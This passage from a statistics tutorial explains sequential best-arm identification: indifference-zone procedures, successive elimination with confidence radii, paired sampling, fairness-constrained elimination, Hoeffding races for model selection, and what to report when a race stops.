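All the tests so far look for a lead too large to be consistent with a tie, so nearly equal arms take a very long time to separate. An experimenter who doesn't care about gaps below some value d, the indifference zone, can ask for less. Paulson gave sequential rules of this kind for normal payoffs with a common variance. Hong and colleagues derive the version for a known variance by applying Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to each pair of arms. After n samples of every arm still active, the procedure drops arm j if, for some active arm i,

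n·(mean_j − mean_i) ≤ −a + λn, where a = σ²·ln((K−1)/δ) / (d−λ).

The means here are empirical, and λ is a number between 0 and d that the experimenter chooses in advance.

The formula for a comes from bounding the probability of eliminating the best arm. Suppose the best arm leads every other by at least d. Its total payoff minus a rival's total, minus λ for each round, rises on average by at least d − λ per round. The best arm loses to this rival only if this difference falls to −a or below. For independent normal payoffs, the probability of that is at most exp(−a(d−λ)/σ²). The formula sets this bound equal to δ/(K−1), so the probability of losing to any of the K − 1 rivals is at most δ. The bound covers all rounds together, so checking after every round needs no further correction. By Ville's inequality, it also holds for any sub-Gaussian payoffs of scale σ, including 0/1 payoffs with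 σ² = 1/4.

For the five arms with d = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a is about 21.9. On the average path, arm 2's total falls behind by 0.1 per round while the permitted deficit shrinks by 0.05, so arm 2 reaches the limit after 21.9/0.15, or about 146 samples. The permitted deficit reaches zero at a/λ, or about 438 samples, and by then only the leader can remain, barring exact ties. The region in which sampling continues is a triangle when plotted against n. If λ were zero, the average path would cross the limit after about 110 samples, but the run would have no maximum length. Choosing λ = d/2 minimizes that maximum.

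Bechhofer's fixed-size plan, with the same d and error probability, takes about 233 samples of every arm. The sequential rule can take longer in an unlucky run, but it usually finishes sooner and drops the poor arms much earlier.

The sequential rule needs fewer samples mainly because it tests a weaker claim. The interval for the difference rules out that arm 2 is at least as good as arm 1, while the sequential rule rules out only that arm 2 is better by 0.1 or more. An observed deficit of 0.1 is twice as far from the second possibility as from the first, so ruling out the second takes a quarter of the samples. The count drops from 438 to 110 when both tests use one-sided shares and λ is zero. Near the end of the triangle, the sequential rule drops an arm for trailing very slightly, and the data may give no real evidence that the arm is worse.

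### Unknown variances and unknown gaps

Kim and Nelson extended the rule in 2001 to normal payoffs with unknown and unequal variances. As Hong and colleagues set it out, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take n₀ samples of every arm, and for each pair of arms estimate the variance S² of the difference between their payoffs.
2. Compute h² = (n₀−1)·[ (2δ/(K−1))^(−2/(n₀−1)) − 1 ].
3. Drop arm j if its empirical mean trails that of another active arm by more than W, where W = h²S²/(2dn) − d/2, or zero if that is negative.
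4. Sample each remaining arm once more and return to step 3, until one arm is left.

The factor h² is larger when n₀ is small, to allow for a poor estimate of the variance. If S² is 1/2, its value for two independent arms that each have variance 1/4, the average crossing for arms 1 and 2 comes at about 190 samples when n₀ is 10 and 140 when n₀ is 30. If the variance were known, it would come at 123. This is lower than the 146 above because Kim and Nelson use a tighter bound on the crossing probability, which Václav Fabian published in 1974.

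Ten initial samples are also risky with 0/1 payoffs, which are far from normally distributed. Arms 1 and 2 give equal payoffs in 74 per cent of independent pairs, so the first ten pairs all show no difference in about one run in twenty. The estimated variance is then zero, and the next pair that differs decides the comparison, even if the worse arm has the higher payoff in that pair.

Choosing d is difficult when nobody knows the gaps. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016), in *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best*, remove the need for it. If two arms have equal means, the sum of their payoff differences wanders no further than roughly √(n ln ln n), by the law of the iterated logarithm. If the means differ, the sum grows in proportion to n. A boundary that grows at a rate between the two will eventually separate any unequal pair, yet a tied pair is likely to stay inside it for ever. With t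 = n/S², their boundary drops the trailing arm when

t × lead ≥ √( (c + ln(t+1))·(t+1) ), where c = −2·ln(2δ/(K−1)).

This is the normal mixture curve of the previous section, applied to a difference. The difference between arms 1 and 2 crosses it at about 734 samples of each arm if S² is 1/2. Because the procedure keeps updating its estimate of the variance, its guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the permitted error shrinks to zero.

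The table compares the tests. All counts are samples per arm on the average path, with a variance of 1/4 for each arm, and the mixture intervals use ρ = 8.5 as before.

| Test | Looks covered | Arms 1 and 2 (gap 0.1) | Arms 1 and 5 (gap 0.6) | What it assumes beyond a known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Hoeffding intervals | One | 1,060 | 30 | Nothing |
| Hoeffding interval for the difference | One | 530 | 15 | Arms sampled independently |
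| Separate mixture intervals | All | 1,440 | 38 | Nothing |
| Mixture interval for the difference | All | 690 | 21 | Arms sampled independently |
| Sequential test with d = 0.1, λ = 0.05 | All | 146 | 34 | Independence, and a best arm that leads by at least 0.1 |
| Boundary with no smallest gap | All | 734 | 16 | An approximate guarantee is acceptable |

Setting a smallest gap reduces the number of samples needed for close comparisons but increases it for easy ones. The sequential test needs more samples for arm 5 than the boundary without a smallest gap, because its sample count is inversely proportional to the gap plus λ, while the other count is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap. For two options, Fan and colleagues calculate that an updated version of Kim and Nelson's procedure needs about one-fifth as many samples as their own when the gap equals d, but more than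 their own once the gap exceeds about five times d.

Their simulations also show that a poor choice of d can make the updated Kim–Nelson procedure slow or unreliable. In one experiment, twenty options had means spaced 0.5 apart and a variance of 10, and the target was a 95 per cent chance of choosing the best one. With d equal to the true gap of 0.5, the Kim–Nelson procedure took about 1,370 samples in total, compared with 2,820 for the new procedure. It took about 3,250 with d at half the gap and 14,700 with d at an eighth of the gap. With d at four times the gap, it stopped after about 260 samples but chose the best option only 70 per cent of the time.

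With the boundary without a smallest gap, sampling may never stop if two arms are exactly tied. Fan and colleagues therefore let the user add a tolerance. Sampling then ends once the boundary is low enough that any arm still active is probably within the tolerance of the best, and the procedure returns the leader. In the five-arm example, a tolerance of 0.01 caps the run at about 98,000 samples per arm. Arms 1 and 2 usually separate long before that, so the tolerance hardly affects the time needed to separate them, and a user who is unsure can safely set it low.

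### Testing all the arms together

Kim and Nelson's procedure is available in leading commercial simulation packages, but it takes more samples than its error target requires. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier, 2015) gives three reasons why procedures of this kind oversample. The largest is that they must meet their error target even in the worst case, where every rival trails the best arm by exactly d, and real problems are usually easier. No procedure with an indifference-zone guarantee can avoid this. The second is that they divide δ among the pairs, which wastes more samples as the number of arms grows. The smallest is that their proofs treat sampling as continuous, although samples arrive one at a time.

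The division of δ is therefore the natural thing to improve. Frazier's 2014 procedure considers all the active arms together, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its empirical mean. It drops an arm when that arm's share of the total weight falls below a threshold, which starts at about 1.3 per cent for five arms and a permitted error probability of 0.05. In the worst case, the procedure's true error probability is very close to the permitted one. The original proof required normal payoffs and known variances. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier extend it to other payoff distributions, but only in the limit as d shrinks to zero.

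Dieker and Kim (2021), in *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures*, measure how far the arms' total payoffs are spread around their common average. When the spread exceeds a limit, the procedure drops the arm with the lowest mean, then applies a new limit to the rest. In simulations it took up to 30 per cent fewer samples than Frazier's procedure in hard cases and about as many in easy ones. Its error rates were near or below the target in every test, but Dieker and Kim could not prove that the error rate stays within the target over the whole sequence of eliminations. Someone who has to defend a result therefore has reason to prefer a pairwise test, despite the extra samples.

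### Pairing the samples

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two arms' variances minus twice their covariance. If the payoffs tend to rise and fall together, much of the noise cancels. Simulation analysts create this correlation by feeding every option the same random inputs, such as the same sequence of customer arrivals, a technique called common random numbers. Scoring predictive models on the same test cases has the same effect. A news site testing headlines usually can't do this, because each visitor sees only one headline.

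Suppose a simulation draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each round. Arm 1 returns 1 if the number is below 0.9, arm 2 returns 1 if it is below 0.8, and each returns 0 otherwise. Arm 2 then returns 1 only when arm 1 does, so the difference is 1 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for independent samples. This doesn't tighten the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because the possible range of a difference is still 2. It does help tests that adapt to the variance, including Kim and Nelson's and the boundary without a smallest gap, which both estimate the variance from paired differences. Dieker and Kim's procedure assumes independent arms.

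A betting test also works well here. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes half of the current total on arm 1 in each pair. A pair that favours arm 1 multiplies the money by 1.5, one that favours arm 2 halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If arm 1 is no better than arm 2, the probability of ever reaching 80 units is at most 1/80, so the total error probability over four such comparisons is at most 0.05. With the shared random numbers, eleven pairs in favour of arm 1 are enough to reach 80 units, which takes about 110 rounds. With independent samples, the same bet takes about 250 rounds.

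Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, build an elimination procedure on this idea without assuming that anyone knows the covariances. In each round it samples several arms at once, and it tests every pair with an empirical Bernstein bound on the differences. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the cost of eliminating arm i by comparison with a better arm j is

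Var(X_j − X_i)/(μ_j − μ_i)² + 1/(μ_j − μ_i).

For arms 1 and 2, this is 35 with independent samples and 19 with the shared random numbers. The second term is 10 in both cases, which limits how much pairing can help with this kind of bound. The test also has large constants, and in the example it would need about 4,100 paired rounds to separate the two arms. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how the number of samples needed depends on covariance than for deciding how many samples to plan for.

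The arm that can eliminate a poor arm with the fewest samples is not always the best arm. Suppose two inventory policies are nearly identical, with the second slightly better than the first, and an unrelated third policy is slightly better still. Comparing the first with the third takes many samples because their results are independent, but when the first two face the same demand, very few samples show that the second is better. A procedure that stops sampling the second policy when it drops it would lose this comparison. Saad and colleagues therefore continue sampling an arm dropped at round t until round 82t. If it hasn't eliminated some other arm by then, the arm that eliminated it can eliminate that other arm with no more samples. The number 82 comes from the proof and looks excessive in practice, since an arm dropped at round 100 would be sampled until round 8,200. Without this extra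 sampling the procedure is just as reliable, but the bound on the number of samples then depends only on each arm's covariance with the best arm.

### Overlap and chains of overlap

A sharper test may still separate two arms whose intervals overlap, as the example with means of 0.88 and 0.79 showed. Overlap also doesn't sort arms into groups of equals. Suppose arms A, B and C have empirical means of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.54, each with a radius of 0.05. Their intervals are 0.65 to 0.75, 0.57 to 0.67 and 0.49 to 0.59. A overlaps B and B overlaps C, but A and C are separated. Putting overlapping arms in the same tier would therefore put all three together, even though A beats C.

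This is harmless for an ordinary elimination procedure, which can eliminate C once any one arm beats it. It matters when the procedure must treat the arms fairly. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) consider decisions such as lending, where the arms are groups of applicants. They require that, with high probability, the algorithm never favours a worse arm over a better one. While the intervals for A and B overlap, either arm could be better, so the algorithm must choose them with equal probability. The same holds for B and C. The algorithm must therefore choose A and C with equal probability too, although the data already show that A is better.

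The fair algorithm samples uniformly from all the arms that a chain of overlapping intervals connects to the arm with the highest upper end. It permanently drops an arm when that chain breaks. In the five-arm example, with the single-look radius, ordinary elimination can drop arm 5 after about 30 samples of each arm. The fairness rule keeps arm 5 as long as its interval overlaps arm 4's and arm 4 is connected to arm 1 through arms 3 and 2. The widest spacings in this chain are 0.2, so it breaks only after about 265 samples of each arm, and the algorithm then drops arms 3, 4 and 5 together.

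A chain of k arms can stretch over k interval widths, so its worst arm may be far below the best. To reduce the loss per round, the algorithm has to shrink the widths to about 1/k, which takes on the order of k² samples of each arm and k³ in all. Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm that is fair by this definition can do better in general, while ordinary methods need a number of rounds proportional only to k. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies the same method to a setting with individual characteristics. It links two arms when their estimated payoffs differ by less than a threshold, which shrinks as the estimates improve.

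### Accepting arms as well as rejecting them

An experimenter who wants the best m of K arms needs a test with three outcomes. The procedure accepts an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely above those of at least K − m others, because at most m − 1 arms could then be better. It rejects an arm once the intervals of at least m others lie entirely above its own. Until one of these happens, the arm is undecided.

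With single-look separate intervals, a procedure for finding the best two of the five arms can reject arm 5 after about 43 samples of each arm, accept arm 1 and reject arm 4 after about 118, and decide on arms 2 and 3 after about 265. Finding the single best arm takes 1,060 samples of each arm because it depends on the gap of 0.1 between arms 1 and 2, which doesn't matter when both are chosen. The difficulty of finding the top m arms depends on the gap between the arms ranked m and m + 1.

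The likelihood-ratio test carries over in the same way. A proposed top-m set is wrong only if some arm outside it is better than some arm inside it, so Tirinzoni and Degenne can check the set by ruling out these pairs one at a time. For the best 10 of 50 arms, there are 400 pairs to check, compared with about 10 billion possible sets.

The problem is harder when the learner has to choose several arms in every round and earns their payoffs, as a shop does when it decides which products to display. Wen, Han and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, explain that the usual comparison with the leader fails because, if the learner chooses S arms per round, an arm can be clearly worse than the leader and still belong among the best S. Comparing with the arm ranked S avoids that mistake, but an arm close to rank S may then look worth exploring, and the round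 loses a lot of payoff if that arm takes the place of the top arm.

Their algorithm therefore sorts the arms into confirmed, active and eliminated sets. Let w be the confidence radius of the least-sampled active arm. The algorithm confirms an arm when its empirical mean is more than 4w above the S-th highest empirical mean, and eliminates it when its mean is more than 2w below that value. Confirmed arms get a place in every round, and the remaining places go to exploring active arms. If the intervals are valid, confirmed arms always belong to the best S − 1, and the algorithm never eliminates one of the best S. The confirmation margin is wider than correctness requires, since a lead of 2w would already prove that the arm is better than the one truly ranked S. Delaying confirmation weakens the guarantee only slightly, because every active arm is within 8w of the best active arm, so a mistaken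 choice between them loses at most 8w per place.

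## Running successive elimination

Successive elimination is a complete procedure built on the separation test, and it does not require knowing the gaps between arms in advance. It drops clearly inferior arms early and keeps sampling close ones until there is enough data to rank them.

### The algorithm

Before sampling starts, the user chooses δ and a radius that stays valid at every look. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the union-bound radius derived earlier is

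r_t = √( ln(π²Kt²/(3δ)) / (2t) ),

where t is the number of samples taken from each active arm. With this radius, the algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Put all K arms in the active set and set t = 1.
2. Sample every active arm once and update its empirical mean.
3. Compute r_t. Every active arm now has t samples, so they all share this radius.
4. Find the leader, which is the active arm with the highest empirical mean. Drop every arm whose empirical mean trails the leader's by at least 2r_t.
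5. If one arm is left, return it. Otherwise, add 1 to t and go back to step 2.

Comparing each arm with the leader is enough, because the shared radius gives the leader's interval the highest lower end. The active set can't become empty, since the current leader is never eliminated. K keeps its original value after arms leave. The loop printed in the 2006 paper mistakenly runs "until |S| > 1", where S is the active set, but it should run until one arm is left.

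A program may check for separation less often if that is more convenient, for example every hundred rounds. The error guarantee still holds because the good event covers every round. With this schedule, an elimination usually comes less than a hundred rounds late.

### Why it works

Let arm 1 be the best arm. The good event, in which every empirical mean is always within r_t of its true mean, has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof assumes this event and uses only arithmetic.

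The procedure never drops arm 1. Suppose arm j leads in round t. Its empirical mean is below μ_j + r_t, and arm 1's is above μ_1 − r_t, so arm j leads arm 1 by less than μ_j − μ_1 + 2r_t. Since μ_j ≤ μ_1, the lead is less than 2r_t, which is too small to drop arm 1.

The algorithm eliminates every other arm i by the first round in which r_t ≤ Δ_i/4. Arm 1 is still active in that round, so the leader's empirical mean is at least as high as arm 1's, which is above μ_1 − r_t. Arm i's empirical mean is below μ_i + r_t. The leader is therefore ahead of arm i by more than Δ_i − 2r_t, which is at least 2r_t because Δ_i ≥ 4r_t. *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (2026) proves the same two facts for a version that checks for separation only at the end of each phase.

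To count the samples, write out the condition r_t ≤ Δ_i/4, which becomes

t ≥ 8·ln(π²Kt²/(3δ)) / Δ_i².

Although t appears on both sides, the logarithm grows so slowly that the smallest solution is of order ln(K/(δΔ_i))/Δ_i². Arm 1 stays until its closest rival leaves, so it takes as many samples as that rival. The total over all arms is therefore of order

Σ Δ_i^(−2)·ln(K/(δΔ_i)),

where the sum runs over the arms other than the best. Counting arm 1 as well at most doubles it. Halving an arm's gap makes that arm a little more than four times as expensive to eliminate.

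The same good event ensures both the correct answer and the limit on samples, so the user gets both with probability at least 1 − δ. If that event fails, the theorem limits neither the error nor the length of the run. It also gives no limit on samples when two arms tie for best, and the algorithm may then never stop.

### The five-arm race

In the running example, K = 5 and δ = 0.05. The procedure can't drop any arm before round 25, because until then 2r_t exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between two arms' observed average rewards.

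If every empirical mean equalled its true mean, the algorithm would eliminate arm i once 2r_t ≤ Δ_i. The proof guarantees that it has eliminated the arm by the time 4r_t ≤ Δ_i. The table gives both rounds for each arm.

| Arm | Gap | Leaves in round, if the empirical means are exact | Leaves by round, on the good event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 82 | 395 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 206 | 979 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 395 | 1,853 |
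| 2 | 0.1 | 4,527 | 20,524 |
| Total samples, all arms | | 9,737 | 44,275 |

Sampling all five arms for 4,527 rounds would take 22,635 samples, so elimination saves 57 per cent.

Arms 1 and 2 account for 9,054 of the 9,737 samples, or 93 per cent. They are the only arms left after round 395, and sampling continues for another 4,132 rounds. Without arm 2, successive elimination on the other four arms would end after about 1,060 samples. Adding poor arms adds few samples. Twenty more arms like arm 5 would add about 2,600 samples to successive elimination, mostly from the new arms themselves, but about 99,000 to equal sampling.

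The same concentration appears in tests of language models. In *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, Kuang and Xia (2026) simulated ten models answering a shared stream of questions to find the best three. Their method queries only the models whose place is still in doubt, except in occasional rounds when it queries all ten. As the gap between the third and fourth models shrank from 0.12 to 0.015, the average number of queries rose from 716 to 26,156, while the number of models queried per question fell from 4.35 to 2.16, so most of the extra questions went to two models. The five-arm race averaged a similar 2.15 arms per round.

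### Why the guarantee is so much longer than a typical race

The proof guarantees the last separation only by round 20,524, but it happens in round 4,527 if the empirical means equal the true means. The proof covers the worst case on the good event, in which arm 1's empirical mean is too low by a full radius and arm 2's is too high by a full radius. The observed lead is then smaller than the true gap by 2r_t, and it must still reach 2r_t for the arms to separate. The radius must therefore fall to a quarter of the gap instead of half, which takes about four and a half times as many samples.

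Errors of that size almost never happen. In round 4,527 the radius is 0.05, while the standard errors of the two empirical means are about 0.0045 and 0.006. Ordinary fluctuations in the difference between those means shift the last separation by several hundred rounds. Under a normal approximation, it falls between rounds 3,000 and 6,000 in about 19 races out of 20. Someone planning this experiment should therefore budget for roughly 13,000 samples, not 44,000, and decide beforehand what to report if the samples run out before the race is finished.

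The wide radius also makes the procedure much safer than the user's accepted error probability of 0.05 requires. For independent arms, Hoeffding's inequality for the difference puts the probability of ever dropping the best of five arms below one in a billion, whatever their means. Narrower intervals can reduce the number of samples by giving up some of this excess safety. With the normal mixture from the section on interval widths (ρ = 8.5), the algorithm would eliminate arms after 38, 80, 143 and 1,444 rounds, using about 3,150 samples in all. Testing the difference directly would roughly halve this again. The algorithm's steps stay the same, and the same proof works for any shared radius that keeps the good event's probability at 1 − δ.

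Even-Dar and colleagues also analyse an easier problem, in which the experimenter knows the list of means but not which arm has which. Comparing the two problems shows how many extra samples successive elimination needs because it doesn't know the gaps. Known gaps fix the schedule in advance, so no confidence radius is needed. At each stage, the experimenter samples the remaining arms up to a planned count and drops the one with the lowest sample mean. With (8/Δ_i²)·ln(2K/δ) samples for arm i, this plan takes about 9,300 samples in the example and has an error probability of at most 0.05. A typical run of successive elimination with the union-bound radius takes only slightly more samples, but the guaranteed bound on its total is nearly five times the plan's total.

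### Working in phases

When the algorithm checks for eliminations every round, the union bound must cover a large number of checks. Jamieson and Jain (2024), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, present a version that checks far less often. In phase ℓ, the algorithm takes enough new samples of each active arm to reduce the radius to 2^(−ℓ), then drops every arm that trails the leader by more than twice that radius. Each phase halves the radius, so even a small gap needs only a few phases. In the bound on total samples, the part of the logarithm that depends on the gap Δ_i shrinks from ln(1/Δ_i) to ln ln(1/Δ_i).

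For moderate gaps this advantage can disappear. With phase lengths adjusted to payoffs between 0 and 1, and with exact means, arm 5 leaves the five-arm race after 72 samples and arms 3 and 4 after 335 each. Arms 1 and 2 need 6,173 each, for a total of about 13,100, compared with 9,737 for checks in every round. The total is higher partly because each phase starts its averages afresh, although Jamieson and Jain note that it is easy to reuse the old samples. An arm also has to wait for the end of a phase to leave, and the last phase is the longest. Phases are more attractive when samples have to run in large batches.

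### Stopping early with a nearly best arm

A user who would accept an ε-optimal arm can stop sampling before only one arm is left. The simplest rule is to return the leader as soon as 2r_t ≤ ε. On the good event, the leader's true mean is at most r_t below its empirical mean, and arm 1's true mean is at most r_t above its empirical mean. Since the leader's empirical mean is at least as high as arm 1's, its true mean is at most 2r_t below arm 1's.

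This rule sets a maximum length for the race that the user can calculate before taking any samples, even if several arms are tied. It saves no rounds when the gap between the top two arms is larger than ε, because elimination usually ends the race first. But if arm 2 had a mean of 0.899, separating it from arm 1 would take about 85 million rounds, whereas a tolerance of 0.1 would stop the race by round 4,527.

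The algorithm can stop even earlier by using the leader's observed lead over the runner-up. On the good event, no other active arm can be better than the leader by more than 2r_t minus this lead, so the algorithm can safely stop once that quantity is at most ε. This happens when the highest upper end among the other arms' intervals is at most ε above the lower end of the leader's interval.

| Tolerance ε | Latest possible stop (2r_t ≤ ε) | Stop in the five-arm race, using the observed lead |
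|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 979 | 395 |
| 0.1 | 4,527 | 979 |
| 0.05 | 20,524 | 1,853 |
| 0.01 | about 651,000 | 3,672 |
| 0 | No limit | 4,527 |

The figures in the last column again assume exact means. With ε = 0.1, the race takes about 2,600 samples instead of 9,700. The arm it returns is almost certainly arm 1, because by round 979 a lead of 0.1 is about six standard errors. But the report should claim only the guaranteed result, which is that the returned arm is within 0.1 of the best.

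Even-Dar and colleagues stop sampling once each of the k surviving arms has been sampled on the order of ln(k/δ)/ε² times, and return the arm with the highest empirical mean. Arms with gaps above ε still need as many samples as before. Each arm within ε of the best needs at most on the order of 1/ε² samples, times a logarithmic factor, so tied arms no longer make the bound infinite.

The radius needed for stopping depends on whether the procedure returns the leader or any survivor. A survivor's empirical mean can be almost 2r_t below the leader's, so its true mean can be almost 4r_t below the best. To make every survivor ε-optimal, the radius must fall to ε/4, which takes more than four times as many samples as the ε/2 needed for the leader. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) uses a phased version that accounts for this. In each phase, the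 algorithm estimates every mean to within an eighth of that phase's resolution. It keeps the arms whose estimates are at most half the resolution below the highest estimate, so each survivor's true mean is at most three quarters of the resolution below the best. Once the resolution is down to ε, the algorithm can return any survivor.

A tolerance can also come from prior knowledge of the means. The algorithm in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) uses a probability distribution over possible problems to calculate a tolerance proportional to δ. It stops when the highest upper end exceeds the highest lower end by no more than this tolerance, then picks a survivor at random. With a shared radius, the difference between those two ends is 2r_t. Picking at random suits a guarantee averaged over problems, where near-ties are rare. Someone with a single problem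 and no reliable prior would do better to return the leader.

Some practical races stop after a set number of consecutive rounds without an elimination. *AdaEva* (2026), a method for testing algorithms written by language models, uses this rule and also stops when the target number of candidates remains. This saves computation in a search that only has to pass good candidates on to the next generation, but a run of rounds without an elimination is poor evidence that the survivors are equally good. In the five-arm race, a limit of 100 such rounds would stop sampling in round 182 with four arms left, 24 rounds before arm 4 would have been eliminated.

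### The Hoeffding races of 1993

Maron and Moore tested elimination on choosing a predictive model. Each arm was a model that predicts an outcome from similar past cases, and the models differed in how many cases they used and how they weighted them. Each sample, or query, measured one model's error on one test point. The alternative to elimination was to test every model on every point.

The races covered six problems, with an error probability of 0.01. Five races started with 95 models and the sixth, ENERGY, with 189. The last column of the table gives the number of queries needed just to test the surviving models on every point, as a share of the full number of queries.

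| Problem | Test points | Models at start | Queries, full testing | Queries, race | Models left | Race as share of full testing | Share for survivors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOT (juggling) | 972 | 95 | 92,340 | 15,637 | 6 | 17% | 6% |
| PROTEIN (structure) | 4,965 | 95 | 471,675 | 349,405 | 60 | 74% | 63% |
| ENERGY (cooling a building) | 2,444 | 189 | 461,916 | 121,400 | 40 | 26% | 21% |
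| POWER (electricity prices) | 210 | 95 | 19,950 | 13,119 | 48 | 66% | 51% |
| POOL (billiard shots) | 259 | 95 | 24,605 | 22,095 | 75 | 90% | 79% |
| DISCONT (artificial data) | 500 | 95 | 47,500 | 25,144 | 29 | 53% | 31% |

Racing saves many queries when a few arms are clearly better than the rest. On ROBOT, it removed 89 of the 95 models and cut the queries by 83 per cent. On POOL, 75 models were left when the test points ran out, and racing cut the queries by only 10 per cent. Testing those 75 models took 19,425 queries, so even removing the other 20 at the start would have saved no more than 21 per cent. In all six problems, the survivors included the model that full testing would have chosen.

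The number of test points also limits how small a difference a race can detect. With 95 models, 259 points and Maron and Moore's corrected radius, two models separate only if their average errors differ by about 35 per cent of the largest possible error. With the 4,965 points of PROTEIN, a difference of 9 per cent is enough, yet 60 models survived, so many of them must have performed about equally well. A race may therefore leave many survivors because it had too few samples or because its arms are close. The final radius shows the smallest difference the race could have detected.

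Racing is still worth using when there are many candidates. Maron and Moore raced random subsets of the ROBOT models and found that the advantage over full testing grew as they added models. A race never takes more queries than full testing, so even on a problem like POOL, the only risk is some extra computation for the bounds.

The nominal error probability of 0.01 is not exact for every problem. The radius depends on an upper limit on the error, which is 1 in classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Numerical prediction may have no obvious limit, so Maron and Moore, in *The Racing Algorithm*, estimated it as the model's average error plus a few standard deviations, and started eliminating models only after about 30 test points. If the estimated limit is too low, the intervals are too narrow.

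The same follow-up paper shows that much of the difficulty on POOL came from the statistical test. When Maron and Moore assumed normally distributed errors and compared models by their differences on the same test points, the POOL race needed about 1,400 queries. The PROTEIN race needed about 4,400, compared with 349,405 originally. This faster method has no proof of correctness and can discard a good model early if its errors are far from normal. In the PROTEIN race, the chosen model's error exceeded the best model's by 0.05 standard deviations of the output, which would be acceptable in many applications.

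Later racing methods for tuning algorithms mostly moved away from Hoeffding's inequality. According to *Using Sequential Statistical Tests for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), the popular F-Race eliminates poor settings with the Friedman test, which compares ranks, and its successors add new candidates between races. *AdaEva* uses the Friedman test after every round. Its significance level applies to a single round, unlike δ, which bounds the probability of error over the whole run.

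Racing methods still perform poorly when the options are close. Kuang and Xia used recorded scores from six language-model benchmarks to search for the best five of 15 models, chosen at even intervals from a ranking of 395. They capped each run at 100,000 questions. Two recent racing methods finished all 100 runs on only one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. On that benchmark they took about 19,000 and 14,000 questions on average, while Kuang and Xia's own method took 1,576. Unlike the two racing methods, theirs compares the models question by question, so it benefits from paired samples.

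Even with better tests, near-ties still take many samples to resolve. Among the 20 highest-scoring models on another benchmark, HellaSwag, the fifth and sixth differed by only six questions in the whole set, a gap of 0.0006. Kuang and Xia's method needed an average of 2.14 million questions, drawn repeatedly from the set, to identify the top five. Setting a tolerance would have avoided most of that sampling.

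### What to record and report

The settings to record before the first sample are K, δ, the payoff range, the radius formula with its constants, the rounds in which the procedure checks for separation, and any tolerance or sample limit. For each eliminated arm, the log should contain the round, the leader at that time, both empirical means and the radius. With these details, a reader can recompute each elimination test and see whether a different radius would have changed the result.

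The final report should say why sampling stopped, because the reason determines what the result means. All the claims below hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, since they all follow from the good event.

| How the race ended | What the experimenter can claim |
|---|---|
| One arm left | It is the best arm |
| Tolerance reached | The leader is within ε of the best arm |
| Samples ran out, or the experimenter stopped for another reason | The best arm is among the survivors, and the leader is below it by at most 2r_t minus the leader's lead over the runner-up |

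Suppose that the five-arm race stops after 1,000 rounds with only arms 1 and 2 remaining. Their empirical means are 0.9 and 0.8, and the confidence radius is 0.099. The experimenter can report that one of these two arms is the best and that arm 1 is at most 0.098 below the best. That may be enough to choose arm 1, but it doesn't establish that arm 1 is better. A report that named only arm 1 would omit the fact that the race stopped before arm 2 was eliminated.

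When several arms survive, the active set is itself a useful result. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for comparing forecasts. An older method from economics reports a set of models that contains the best ones with a stated probability, but only for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. The 2024 paper constructs sets that, with a stated probability, contain all the best models at all times simultaneously. The active set of successive elimination has the same property when the means are fixed. The good event keeps every arm tied for best in the set, so a reader can safely treat eliminated arms as inferior.

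Permanent elimination may not be appropriate if performance changes over time. In a study of wind gust forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that some methods left the set and later returned, either after changes in the underlying weather model or because the methods adapted at different speeds. The report should therefore state that the procedure assumed fixed means, and give the dates of the samples if there is reason to doubt that assumption.

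The final table should list each arm's number of samples, empirical mean and confidence interval at the time the arm was eliminated or sampling ended. The intervals have to use the radius that is valid at every check, not the one for a single check at the end. An eliminated arm's final mean is likely to be slightly too low, since arms tend to be eliminated after a run of unusually low rewards, but the interval allows for this bias.

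Interim reports should include means and intervals as well as sample counts. Jamieson and Nowak simulated a race among six arms and found that elimination "peels one arm away at a time", so it is hard to tell the winner from how the samples are divided until late in the run. In the five-arm race, arms 1 and 2 have equal counts until the last separation.

A user may have the answer they need before the algorithm finishes. If the only question is whether arm 3 is the best, the user can stop when arm 3 is eliminated, around round 395, without waiting for arms 1 and 2 to be separated. Kuang and Xia simulated this kind of saving with 12 models, where the third and fourth differed by only 0.005. Identifying the top three took about 183,000 queries on average. Deciding whether the first-ranked or the tenth-ranked model belonged to the top three took about 450 queries in each case.

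## How many samples elimination needs

Successive elimination takes on the order of Σ Δ_i^(−2)·ln(K/(δΔ_i)) samples. Every reliable procedure needs part of this number. The rest, which includes a factor logarithmic in the number of arms, comes from the way successive elimination compares arms. Several algorithms remove that factor, but at realistic problem sizes most of them take more samples than the methods they were meant to improve on.

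### The cost no procedure can avoid

A procedure that always returned arm 1 would solve the five-arm example without sampling. Lower bounds on sample counts therefore apply only to procedures whose error probability is at most δ whatever the means are.

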